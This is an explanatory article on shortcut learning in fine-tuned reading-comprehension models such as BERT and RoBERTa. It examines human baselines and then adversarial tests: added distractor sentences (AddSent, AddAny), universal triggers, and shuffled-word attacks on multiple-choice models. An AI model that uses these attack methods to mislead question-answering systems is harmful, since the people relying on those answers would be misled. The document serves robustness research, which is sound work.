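# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned question-answering models, and why high test scores mislead

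## What does a human-level score on a question-answering test measure?

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing in which a program answers questions in ordinary language. In reading comprehension, one of its most studied forms, the program also receives a relevant passage. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are public collections of passages, questions and reference answers. Benchmarks often include a human baseline, which is the score people obtained under the benchmark's own procedure.

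In 2018 and 2019, two language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, reached or passed the human baseline on several well-known benchmarks. Yet models with such scores go wrong when someone adds a distracting sentence to the passage. The usual explanation is shortcut learning, in which models learn statistical patterns in the dataset that let them predict the answer without doing the reading the questions call for. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the score is produced and what it estimates.

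### Two kinds of question

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) consists of extractive questions, meaning that each answer is a span, or unbroken run of words, in the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the text. One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensation "that falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader finds the sentence and sees that "under" introduces a cause here and not a place, but a rule that returned the first noun after "falls" would give the same answer.

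*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, which teachers wrote in their own words. One story is set when the receiver of a letter still paid the postage. A mailman brings a letter to a girl named Alice, who studies the envelope, hands it back and says she cannot afford it. After a gentleman pays for her, she explains that signs on the envelope had already given her the news from her fiancé. One exam question is why she handed the letter back. The right option is that she already knew what was in the letter. A wrong option, that she had no money for the postage, repeats her own words almost exactly.

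In SQuAD 1.0 and 1.1, every question has its answer in the passage, so a model can do well by choosing whichever span seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) raised this objection to their own benchmark in *Know What You Don't Know* and added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, though it contains something that looks like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against whale hunting and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives. On the enlarged dataset, SQuAD 2.0, a model must abstain on such questions.

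### How BERT and RoBERTa learn the task

BERT is a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words to the left and right. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the network on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no questions or labels. The network learns to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the rest. The training procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged, so that the network doesn't come to depend on the mask symbol, which never occurs in later tasks. The network also learns to predict whether two stretches of text followed each other in the original document.

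RoBERTa has the same architecture as the larger BERT model but was trained differently. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, used 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT, and much larger batches. They also masked a new random selection of words each time a text was repeated and dropped BERT's next-sentence prediction task. They concluded that BERT had been trained too little.

Fine-tuning comes next: further training on the labelled examples of one task. For SQuAD the question and the passage enter the network as one sequence, and the network produces a vector Tᵢ for each token i. Devlin and colleagues add only two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

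Pᵢ = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the dot stands for the dot product and the sum runs over the tokens of the paragraph. The same formula with E gives the probability of each end position. A candidate span from i to j has the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the span with the highest score among those that do not end before they start. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct start and the correct end. In the larger BERT the two new vectors amount to 2,048 numbers, but fine-tuning also adjusts the 340 million parameters that come from pre-training. It is quick work: Devlin and colleagues needed about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning.

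For SQuAD 2.0, the model must also decide whether to answer. BERT treats "no answer" as a span located at a special marker at the start of the sequence, and it answers only if its best real span outscores that one by a margin tuned on the development set (questions set aside for such choices). For RACE, Liu and colleagues join the passage, the question and one option into a single sequence, and repeat this for each of the four options. A small output layer scores each option from the vector at the start of its sequence, and the model chooses the option with the highest score.

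During training, the only feedback a model gets is which span or option is correct. Using any property of the input that helps predict the answer will reduce the training error, whether or not it involves reading comprehension.

### Scores beside the human baseline

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of predicted answers that exactly match one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It treats the predicted and reference answers as unordered collections of words and combines precision (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction) using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

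If the reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" and the model predicts "Bernadette Soubirous", precision is 1 because both predicted words occur in the reference, and recall is 2/3 because they cover two of its three words. F1 is then 0.8. Exact match is 0, although few people would call the answer wrong. When a question has several references, the highest F1 counts, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. On a question without an answer, the model gets 1 on both metrics if it abstains and 0 otherwise. RACE uses only accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the model picks the right option.

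These are the published results, which belong to the history of the field by now. The BERT figures are for its larger version.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match / F1 | 82.3 / 91.2 | 85.1 / 91.8 | 88.9 / 94.6 (development set) |
| SQuAD 2.0, exact match / F1 | 86.9 / 89.5 | 80.0 / 83.1 | 86.8 / 89.8 |
| RACE, accuracy | 73.3 (crowdworkers) | 72.0 | 83.2 |

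The scores in the table are not all directly comparable. BERT's SQuAD 1.1 result includes extra training on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, which added a few tenths of a point; a combination of seven such models reached 87.4 and 93.2. For RoBERTa on SQuAD 1.1, Liu and colleagues report only a development-set score. Even so, scores clearly rose quickly. When SQuAD 2.0 came out in June 2018, the best model its creators tried scored 23.2 F1 points below people. RoBERTa was level with people by July 2019.

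On SQuAD 1.1, the single BERT model beats the human baseline by 2.8 points in exact match but by only 0.6 in F1. When Rajpurkar and colleagues first scored people on the dataset, they found that mismatches between human answers and the reference usually involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and seldom the substance. Part of BERT's lead in exact match therefore probably comes from predicting where crowdworkers start and end an answer, after training on 87,599 examples.

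### Where the human baselines come from

The human score on the first SQuAD measures how closely one crowdworker's answer to each question agrees with the answers of a few others. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each development and test question, took the second as the "human prediction" and scored it against the others. Workers earned $9 an hour, and the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes. They could also leave a question blank, and at least one of the additional workers did so on 2.6% of the questions. A model's answer can match any of the references, including the one used as the human prediction, so the model has an extra chance of a match.

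SQuAD 2.0 has a more reliable human baseline than SQuAD 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018) collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer, which removes many individual mistakes. They also acknowledged that the single-worker method had probably underestimated human accuracy on SQuAD 1.1. But voting can't remove every error. When they checked 100 development questions labelled unanswerable, they found that 7 had an answer. Questions with that label make up just under half of the test set, so if the same error rate holds there, people lose credit for correct answers on about 3% of the test set.

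The human score depends heavily on how it is measured. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset built on news articles, measured human performance on SQuAD by a different procedure and reported an F1 of 80.7, where the SQuAD team had reported 90.5. The two estimates differ by almost ten points, while BERT's margin over people on SQuAD 1.1 was 0.6 points.

RACE has two figures for human performance, 73.3 and 94.5, and RoBERTa's score of 83.2 is ten points above the first and eleven below the second. The 73.3 comes from crowdworkers who answered a sample of 500 test questions and also had to label the type of reasoning in each one. Sampling alone gives that figure a standard error of about two points. Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had taken care over the long high-school passages, so they also reported a "ceiling" of 94.5, the percentage of questions they judged to be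 unambiguous and to have a correct answer. That is the most a perfect reader could hope to score, not a result anyone achieved. Neither figure shows how the pupils for whom teachers wrote the exams would have done.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) give the fullest critique of such comparisons in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding). By then the best systems led the human baselines by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, and people ranked 30th on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. Besides the arbitrary single annotator, Declerck and colleagues point to low pay, which may have led people to answer carelessly, and to the practice on other benchmarks of testing people on a small part of the questions and systems on all of them.

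Their argument about faulty reference answers is the most relevant to shortcuts. When the reference answer is wrong or debatable, a person who reads well cannot know what the annotator wrote. A trained system may still give the expected answer, because it has learned correlations that hold in both the training and test questions. A superhuman score on such questions could therefore be a sign of shortcut use. However, the errors they document come from SuperGLUE, a different suite of language tests, so they do not show how often this happens on SQuAD.

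Declerck and colleagues see no real evidence that these systems have superhuman ability, but they add that we can't claim people are better either without properly designed experiments. That seems right. A fairer baseline would change the human scores in the table, probably raising them, but it would not show how the models arrive at their answers.

### What a held-out score estimates

SQuAD's test questions are a held-out set, which means they come from the same source as the training questions but are not used in training. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so a model cannot succeed by memorising the test passages during training. Some other datasets are split less carefully. Declerck and colleagues describe an analysis of WebQuestions, a dataset whose questions can be asked without a passage, in which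 the language model BART's exact-match score fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training.

Even after a clean split, the training and test sets have a common origin. Let P be the process that generates pairs of an input x and a correct answer y, including the choice of Wikipedia articles, the crowdworking platform, the instructions, the four minutes per paragraph and the workers' own habits. If training and test data both come from P, the average test score estimates the expected score on further questions from P. This estimate is very precise for SQuAD 1.1, where a score of 85% on the 9,533 test questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because the questions cluster in 46 articles. The same precision is not guaranteed for questions from any other source.

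A cue, such as a word or a position, may go together with the right answer because of how the workers wrote their questions. It will then do so about as often in the test questions as in the training questions, since workers wrote both under the same conditions. A rule built on the cue will therefore also give correct answers on the held-out set. Du, He and colleagues (2022) observe in their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, that test sets drawn from the training distribution have the same kinds of bias as the training data, so this type of evaluation fails to reveal the problem.

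In a toy experiment that isolates the effect, reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned, however large it is.

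Geirhos and colleagues use cases like this to define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution, but fail on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from both. An overfitted rule, by contrast, fits the training examples but fails even on the held-out ones. The intended solution works on all three kinds of data, though Geirhos and colleagues admit that which solution counts as intended is subjective. For SQuAD, it would be to return the span that the passage supports as an answer.

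Du and colleagues describe shortcut learning as heavy reliance on features that help only within the training distribution, together with a failure to learn the features that carry meaning. The claim that a model has failed to learn those features is stronger and harder to establish, since the model could use a cue when it finds one and read the text when it doesn't. Here, "shortcut" means only a decision rule that works on most of a dataset's questions without the ability that the dataset's makers wanted to test.

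An average score can hide large differences in performance on some questions. In a hypothetical dataset, a shortcut applies to 90% of the questions and is right on 97% of those, but it is right on only 20% of the rest. Its overall score is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 20 = 89.3%. A reader who is right on 90% of both kinds of question scores only 0.7 points higher. On a test set the size of SQuAD 1.1's, that difference is hardly more than sampling noise, and a leaderboard would show the two as near equals, even though the shortcut scores 20% and the reader 90% on the questions where the shortcut fails.

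The score on each group also cannot be recovered from the average. With the same 90-to-10 mixture, a total of 89.3% is compatible with any score from 0 to 100% on the smaller group, as long as the score on the larger group falls correspondingly from 99.2% to 88.1%. The total score can separate the two candidates only if the mixture changes. On a test set with equal numbers of both sorts of question, the shortcut would drop to 58.5%, while the reader would still score 90%.

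## How far do scores fall when the text is perturbed?

Researchers can edit held-out questions to expose a shortcut that the original questions don't reveal. They make a controlled change, called a perturbation, so that the suspected shortcut leads to a wrong answer but a careful human reader would still give the same answer.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models on perturbed SQuAD text a year before BERT appeared. Others have since tested BERT and RoBERTa on the same test sets, so we can see what pre-training changed.

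### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang suspected that models look for a span of the right type close to words from the question. In one SQuAD paragraph, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, one of the stronger models of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF now answered "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence gives a different number, doesn't mention anyone's age and is about a different game.

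Formally, an adversary A is a function that takes a passage p, a question q, its answer a and sometimes the model f, and returns a new example. The adversarial score is

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

where D is the set of test examples and v is the F1 of the model's answer. Without A, this is the ordinary test score. Jia and Liang set two conditions on A. A person must still judge the stored answer to be correct, and the new example must be close to the old one. Their adversaries leave q and a alone and replace p with p + s, where s is a distractor sentence at the end of the paragraph. They avoided the middle of the paragraph because an insertion there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

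Their main adversary, AddSent, writes s in four steps. The example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with a nearby word in a space of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. Here it is "Central Park".
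3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the sentence, and three more discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer. AddSent runs the model on each surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

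If the first step finds nothing to change, or no version passes the fourth step, the example stays unchanged. An AddSent test set therefore contains some ordinary SQuAD questions, which raises every score on it.

AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one of the surviving versions at random, without querying the model. AddAny doesn't require grammatical sentences. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time, choosing from 20 other common words and the words in the question. At each position, it keeps the word that most reduces the model's expected F1, calculated from its probabilities for the possible answers. The result is gibberish containing many words from the question. A variant called AddCommon uses only the common words.

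### Sixteen models and the crowdworkers

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. The best model scored 46.6 under AddSent and 56.0 under AddOneSent. Jia and Liang had used only four of the sixteen models to design the attack, so the low scores of the other twelve show that it was not tuned to particular models.

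AddAny reduced the same four models' average F1 to 6.7, and AddCommon reduced it to 46.1. The AddAny figure depends on a search against one particular model, so AddAny mostly reveals weak spots of individual models. Word sequences that reduced the combined version of BiDAF to 2.7 left a model called Match-LSTM at 48.8. AddSent's sentences transfer between models much better, which suggests a weakness that the models share. Sentences chosen against Match-LSTM left the combined BiDAF at 39.1, compared with 46.9 for randomly chosen sentences and 34.2 for sentences chosen against BiDAF itself.

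Three crowdworkers also answered each version of a question in the same tests, and a majority vote decided the final answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original questions, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. Most of the 13.1-point drop under AddSent probably comes from the scoring rather than from the added sentences misleading people. AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of a question, and people make occasional mistakes whatever the text says.

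Suppose people answer 5% of questions wrongly through inattention, and the added sentence never affects them. If each question comes in five versions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The worst-of-five score would then be 77.4%, even though the added sentences misled nobody. Real errors of this kind cluster on hard questions, and some questions have fewer than five versions, so the true effect must be smaller. A fine-tuned model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so it loses points under the worst-of-five rule only if the wording of the added sentence changes its answer.

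AddOneSent therefore gives the fairer comparison. People lose 3.4 points on it, and the sixteen models lose 28.8 on average.

Models and people also make different kinds of errors. When one of the four main models answered correctly on the original text but incorrectly under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had made BiDAF answer incorrectly. Seven had small grammatical mistakes, and only one could be read as answering the question, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

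Two patterns in the answers that stayed correct suggest that the models were matching words. Of the questions BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The questions it still answered correctly were also shorter, with 32.7% having at most eight words, compared with 11.8% of the failures. AddSent often changes only a word or two of a question, so a distractor made from a long question keeps most of the question's words, while one made from a short question may share few of them.

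### What pre-training changed

None of the sixteen models was a pre-trained encoder like BERT. The F1 scores below come from several later experiments, all with models fine-tuned on ordinary SQuAD 1.1 without training on distractors.

| | Original questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen earlier models, average | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 51.0 to 54.0 | 63.4 to 64.8 |
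| BERT-large | 90.9 | 59.3 | 69.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The lower figures for BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, come from *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019), which reports the best of at least three runs. The higher ones come from *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). The BERT-large scores come from *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (2020), and the RoBERTa-large scores come from *InfoBERT* (2020). *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* also reports scores of 72.3 and 79.3 for RoBERTa-large, which give the *InfoBERT* result some support.

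BERT-base is less of an advance than it appears from its scores. In Yeh and Chen's experiment, it scored 16.8 points higher than the average earlier model under AddOneSent, but it was already 13.1 points ahead on the original questions. Adding a distractor lowered its score by 25.1 points, not much less than the average drop of 28.8 points for the earlier models. Yeh and Chen also list FusionNet, a combination of several models built before BERT, at 51.4 under AddSent, slightly above their BERT-base.

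RoBERTa-large loses 12.9 points under AddOneSent, less than half the earlier average. On this test, the sixteen models trail people by an average of 42.6 points, BERT-large by 20.1 and RoBERTa-large by 8.6, so about four fifths of the gap has closed. Since RoBERTa-large and BERT-large share an architecture, the improvement between them presumably comes mostly from RoBERTa's longer training on more text, though different teams fine-tuned the two models. The remaining gap is still substantial. RoBERTa-large scores 0.9 points above people on the original questions but 8.6 points below them when one sentence that doesn't answer the question is added, a drop nearly four times as large as theirs.

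The table also understates how often a distractor works, because some of its examples have none. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (Chen and Durrett, 2020) counted only the examples that AddSent had altered, and only questions with a word such as "who" or "what". BERT-base scored 39.2 on these, down from 87.8 on normal SQuAD questions of the same sort. This score is consistent with the table's 51 to 54 if AddSent altered roughly 70 to 75% of the examples and BERT-base did as well as usual on the rest. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover somewhat different questions. The unaltered examples also raise the human scores.

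*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports scores for BERT-base that don't fit the table. They are 65.7 under AddSent and 74.3 under AddOneSent, about ten points or more above the other measurements. Chance is an unlikely explanation because results varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs, so the data or scoring probably differed. In the same experiment, DeBERTa-large, a later pre-trained encoder, scored 86.5 and 89.1. Its lead of about 15 points over BERT-base under AddOneSent suggests that stronger encoders continued to improve after RoBERTa. Its 89.1 also equals the human score, but that comparison is less safe because of the probable difference in data or scoring.

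New distractors produce similar falls. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, generated their own distractors by a procedure close to AddOneSent. BERT fell from 88.4 to 63.8 and RoBERTa from 91.5 to 70.5. SpanBERT, a BERT variant trained to fill in whole masked phrases, fell from 91.5 to 68.6. RoBERTa lost 21.0 points here, compared with 12.9 in the table. The two losses can't be compared directly because the distractors were different, and RoBERTa's lower starting score suggests this was a smaller version of the model.

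BERT is also vulnerable to word strings that aren't tailored to individual questions. Other researchers had used a search to find "universal triggers", fixed sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any passage. When Chen and Durrett tried these on BERT-base, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 78.5 on "who" questions and from 76.5 to 59.7 on "why" questions. AddAny caused much larger losses in the earlier models, but it runs a new search for each question instead of relying on a fixed trigger that has to work on every passage.

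### Multiple-choice questions and unreadable text

A multiple-choice model can still prefer the option whose words appear in the passage, even though it cannot copy a fake answer from it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* by adding nonsense text. They fine-tuned BERT normally on each dataset and changed only the test questions.

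The main attack joins the question and all the wrong options into one sequence, shuffles its words and adds the result to the end of the passage. In one story, the narrator woke at 7:00. The question asks about the wake-up time, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added text reads "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" It mixes the words of the wrong option with those of the question without stating anything.

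To make sure the text was unreadable, Si and colleagues computed a degree of shuffling. This is the number of edits needed to turn the original sequence into the shuffled one, divided by the sequence's length. They reshuffled until the degree exceeded a threshold, and they also reshuffled if a wrong option was still intact. The average degree was above 0.65 on every dataset.

On RACE-M, the middle-school part of RACE, BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so BERT's margin over guessing shrank from 50.6 points to 16.0. On the high-school part, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 34.5%. On MCScript, a dataset of stories about everyday activities with two options per question, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 36.2%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

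With the gibberish added, BERT scored 36.2% on MCScript, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The added words must therefore have made BERT favour the wrong option, rather than merely confusing it. This is stronger evidence of word matching than a fall to chance would have been.

Si and colleagues also changed the wrong options while leaving the passage intact. In one version, they replaced each wrong option with a sentence from the passage whose words had been shuffled. Only the correct option was still readable, yet BERT's accuracy was 14.5% on MCScript and 48.3% on RACE-M. On MCScript, BERT chose the shuffled options far more often than the sensible answer because they consisted entirely of words from the passage.

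The size of the effect depends heavily on which words the experimenters add. When they added the correct answer to each wrong option and shuffled the words together, BERT still scored 65.1% on RACE-M and 75.4% on MCScript. On DREAM, a dataset of dialogues with three options, its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 76.1%. Words from the right answer gave the wrong options little advantage over it, and the scrambled order may have helped BERT reject them. BERT does worst when the scrambling gives a wrong option more words in common with the passage.

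The attacks use text that BERT would rarely be given in practice, so whether they test reading fairly needs a separate argument. They also use a model trained on intact questions. In other experiments, Si and colleagues removed or shuffled text during training, which helps show how much of the score depends on the lost information.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

A model can react wrongly to a change in the text in two opposite ways. It is overstable if its answer stays the same when a change of meaning should have altered it, and oversensitive if its answer changes although the meaning has not. A familiar example of oversensitivity is an image classifier that relabels a picture after a change in the pixels too small for a person to see.

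Jia and Liang class the failure on AddSent as overstability because of how they make the distractor, although it resembles oversensitivity in that the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same. They compare the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with the distractor "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Only the first could answer a question about Tesla. A model that treats the second as equally good evidence has ignored a change of person and year that makes the sentence irrelevant. Its answer changes because it fails to tell the two sentences apart.

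A shortcut based on shared words will be overstable, because replacing one name leaves most of the overlap intact. It can also be oversensitive, because a faithful rewording may remove the words it depends on. Testing only one kind of change can therefore miss one of these failures.

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are a handwritten test of overstability, since they look like answerable ones. Tran and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on these questions also helps models withstand added sentences. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 50%, and compared the result for each question before and after the attack.

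Under attack, RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 24.5% of the questions. Fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 cut this to 8.0%, but the model switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on another 20.5%. Its F1 under attack was 58.0, compared with 70.5 for the version fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1. SQuAD 2.0 had trained the model to reject near misses, and one near miss at the end of the paragraph was often enough to make it switch to "unanswerable". This error is closer to oversensitivity, because the paragraph still contained the evidence for the correct answer.

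When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 version scored 75.1 under attack, 4.6 points higher than the other version. BERT and SpanBERT also improved, by 5.8 and 7.2 points. So the models had learned something useful about telling sentences apart, though the distractor still lowered their scores by 15 to 19 points.

### Paraphrased questions

The direct test of oversensitivity is to paraphrase the question. Jia and Liang decided against this in 2017 because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which made automatic paraphrasing too unreliable. A recent experiment shows that this is still a problem.

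Yadav, Harjule and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks*, tested RoBERTa, BERT-base and two lighter variants of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, on SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which a question may depend on earlier ones. They used a language model to reword each question and a second model to turn the old and new wordings into vectors. They kept a pair if the cosine similarity of its vectors was between 0.75 and 0.98. They set the lower limit to exclude changes of meaning and the upper limit to exclude trivial rewordings.

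RoBERTa scored an F1 of 75.0 on the reworded answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, DistilBERT 70.3, BERT-base 68.9 and ALBERT 63.5. These scores measure how closely a model's answers match the dataset's reference answers, not the model's own answers to the original wording. A model therefore loses points for a question it gets wrong in both wordings, even though the rewording made no difference.

A fall could still be measured if there were a matching F1 for the original wording. The only F1 scores that Yadav and colleagues report for it come from another experiment, in which they randomly switched off 10% of the network's units and averaged over fifty runs. The two sets of scores for answerable questions make an odd pair:

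| | SQuAD 2.0, original wording, units switched off | SQuAD 2.0, reworded | QuAC, original wording, units switched off | QuAC, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.1 | 75.0 | 19.4 | 25.5 |
| BERT-base | 61.4 | 68.9 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| DistilBERT | 85.0 | 70.3 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT | 61.8 | 63.5 | 11.1 | 28.3 |

In six of the eight comparisons, the models score higher on the reworded questions. Rewording is unlikely to have made the questions that much easier, so something else must differ between the experiments.

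On SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, the four models scored between 77 and 82 in the experiment with switched-off units, but almost zero in the experiment with reworded questions. A question with no answer in the passage normally still has none after a faithful paraphrase, so the near-zero scores probably mean that the second experiment gave the models no way to abstain. That would also help explain the higher scores on answerable questions. When Tran and colleagues stopped BERT from abstaining, its F1 on ordinary answerable questions rose from 78.4 to 88.5 with no change in the text.

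Some of the rewordings also change what is being asked. "Who did Shirley leave at Oswego?" became "Who left Shirley in Oswego?", which swaps who left and who was left behind. The reference answer, "garrisons", no longer fits, so a model is right not to give it. Another rewording drops "for British" from a question about troops defeated in a battle, and three of the four models then give a number other than the reference. The two Shirley questions share nearly all their important words, so the filter can accept them as equivalent if its similarity score gives too little weight to word order, which is the same weakness that AddSent exposes in question-answering models.

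Other examples do keep the meaning. One question asks what Loudoun did, "given the strength of French forces at Louisberg", and the paraphrase only moves that phrase to the end. BERT-base answered the paraphrase with a massacre at Fort William Henry, but the reference answer is that he returned to New York. The published example doesn't include BERT-base's answer to the original question, so even here it is unclear whether the new word order caused the mistake.

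Automatic scoring also marks some correct answers wrong. Three annotators re-examined a sample of the answers to reworded questions, all of which the automatic measures had marked wrong. By majority vote, they judged 45.8% of RoBERTa's answers and 39.3% of DistilBERT's to be correct.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that even accurate models struggle to answer consistently when the wording changes. Their examples make this plausible, but their scores don't measure it. A suitable measure would be the share of questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording but gets wrong when paraphrased, with people confirming that each paraphrase keeps the meaning and the same rules about abstaining applied to both versions. Tran and colleagues come close to this by counting the correct answers that models lose when a distractor is added. This is one reason the evidence for overstability in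 these models is much firmer than the evidence for oversensitivity to paraphrase.

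## How much of the score survives when words are removed or shuffled?

In an ablation, researchers delete or scramble part of the input and count how many questions a model still answers correctly. Unlike adding distractors or paraphrasing, this removes some of the evidence for the answer. If BERT does nearly as well when the passage's words are shuffled, most of its score did not depend on word order.

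Most of these experiments use one of two designs, which measure different things. In the first, researchers fine-tune a model on normal text and damage only the test questions. The result shows how much the model depends on the words or word order they removed, although a low score may also reflect how unlike the training data the damaged text is. In the second, researchers damage the training questions in the same way too. Because the model can adapt to damaged text, its score gives a better estimate of how much information about the right answers remains in the input, but it is a different model from the one whose high score was in doubt.

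### Which questions need which skills?

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) used ablations to examine datasets rather than models. They listed twelve skills that reading might call for, such as following word order or working out what a pronoun refers to. For each skill, they defined an ablation that removes the features the skill works on from the question and its passage. If a model answers correctly both before and after the ablation, a model can solve that question without the skill.

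If the model gets x right and σᵢ(x) wrong, this model needed the missing features, but that doesn't prove the question requires them. However many models fail, another might still manage without those features. One success is enough to show that a question can be answered without a skill, so the analysis needs only one reasonably strong model. The method can't be used on questions that the model gets wrong before any features are removed.

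Six of the ablations concern reading in a narrow sense. They cut the question down to its question word, delete the passage's content words, delete its function words (such as "the" and "of"), replace words with part-of-speech codes, keep only the sentences most similar to the question, or shuffle all the words of the passage. The other six concern reasoning. They shuffle the words within each sentence, shuffle the sentences, replace numbers with random ones, or delete pronouns, logical words such as "not", or causal words such as "because".

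In extractive datasets, the shuffling can leave some word order intact. The answer has to remain an unbroken span, so Sugawara and colleagues cut the text into pieces as long as the answer and shuffled the pieces. When the answer has three words, each three-word piece keeps its internal order.

### BERT-large on ten datasets

Sugawara and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on the original training questions of ten datasets and altered only the development questions, except in the part-of-speech test, where they also trained on coded text. The table shows four of the datasets, and its last column gives the average over all ten. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. MCTest has multiple-choice questions about short fictional stories.

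| | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | RACE (accuracy) | MCTest (accuracy) | Average share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 100% |
| Sentence order shuffled | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8 | 82.5 | 95.4% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 80.3 | 89.2% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 78.5% |
| Most similar sentences only | 68.5 | 16.9 | 52.1 | 50.3 | 69.6% |
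| All passage words shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 61.6% |
| Function words only | 17.4 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 32.2 | 51.4% |
| Part-of-speech codes | 61.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 47.4% |

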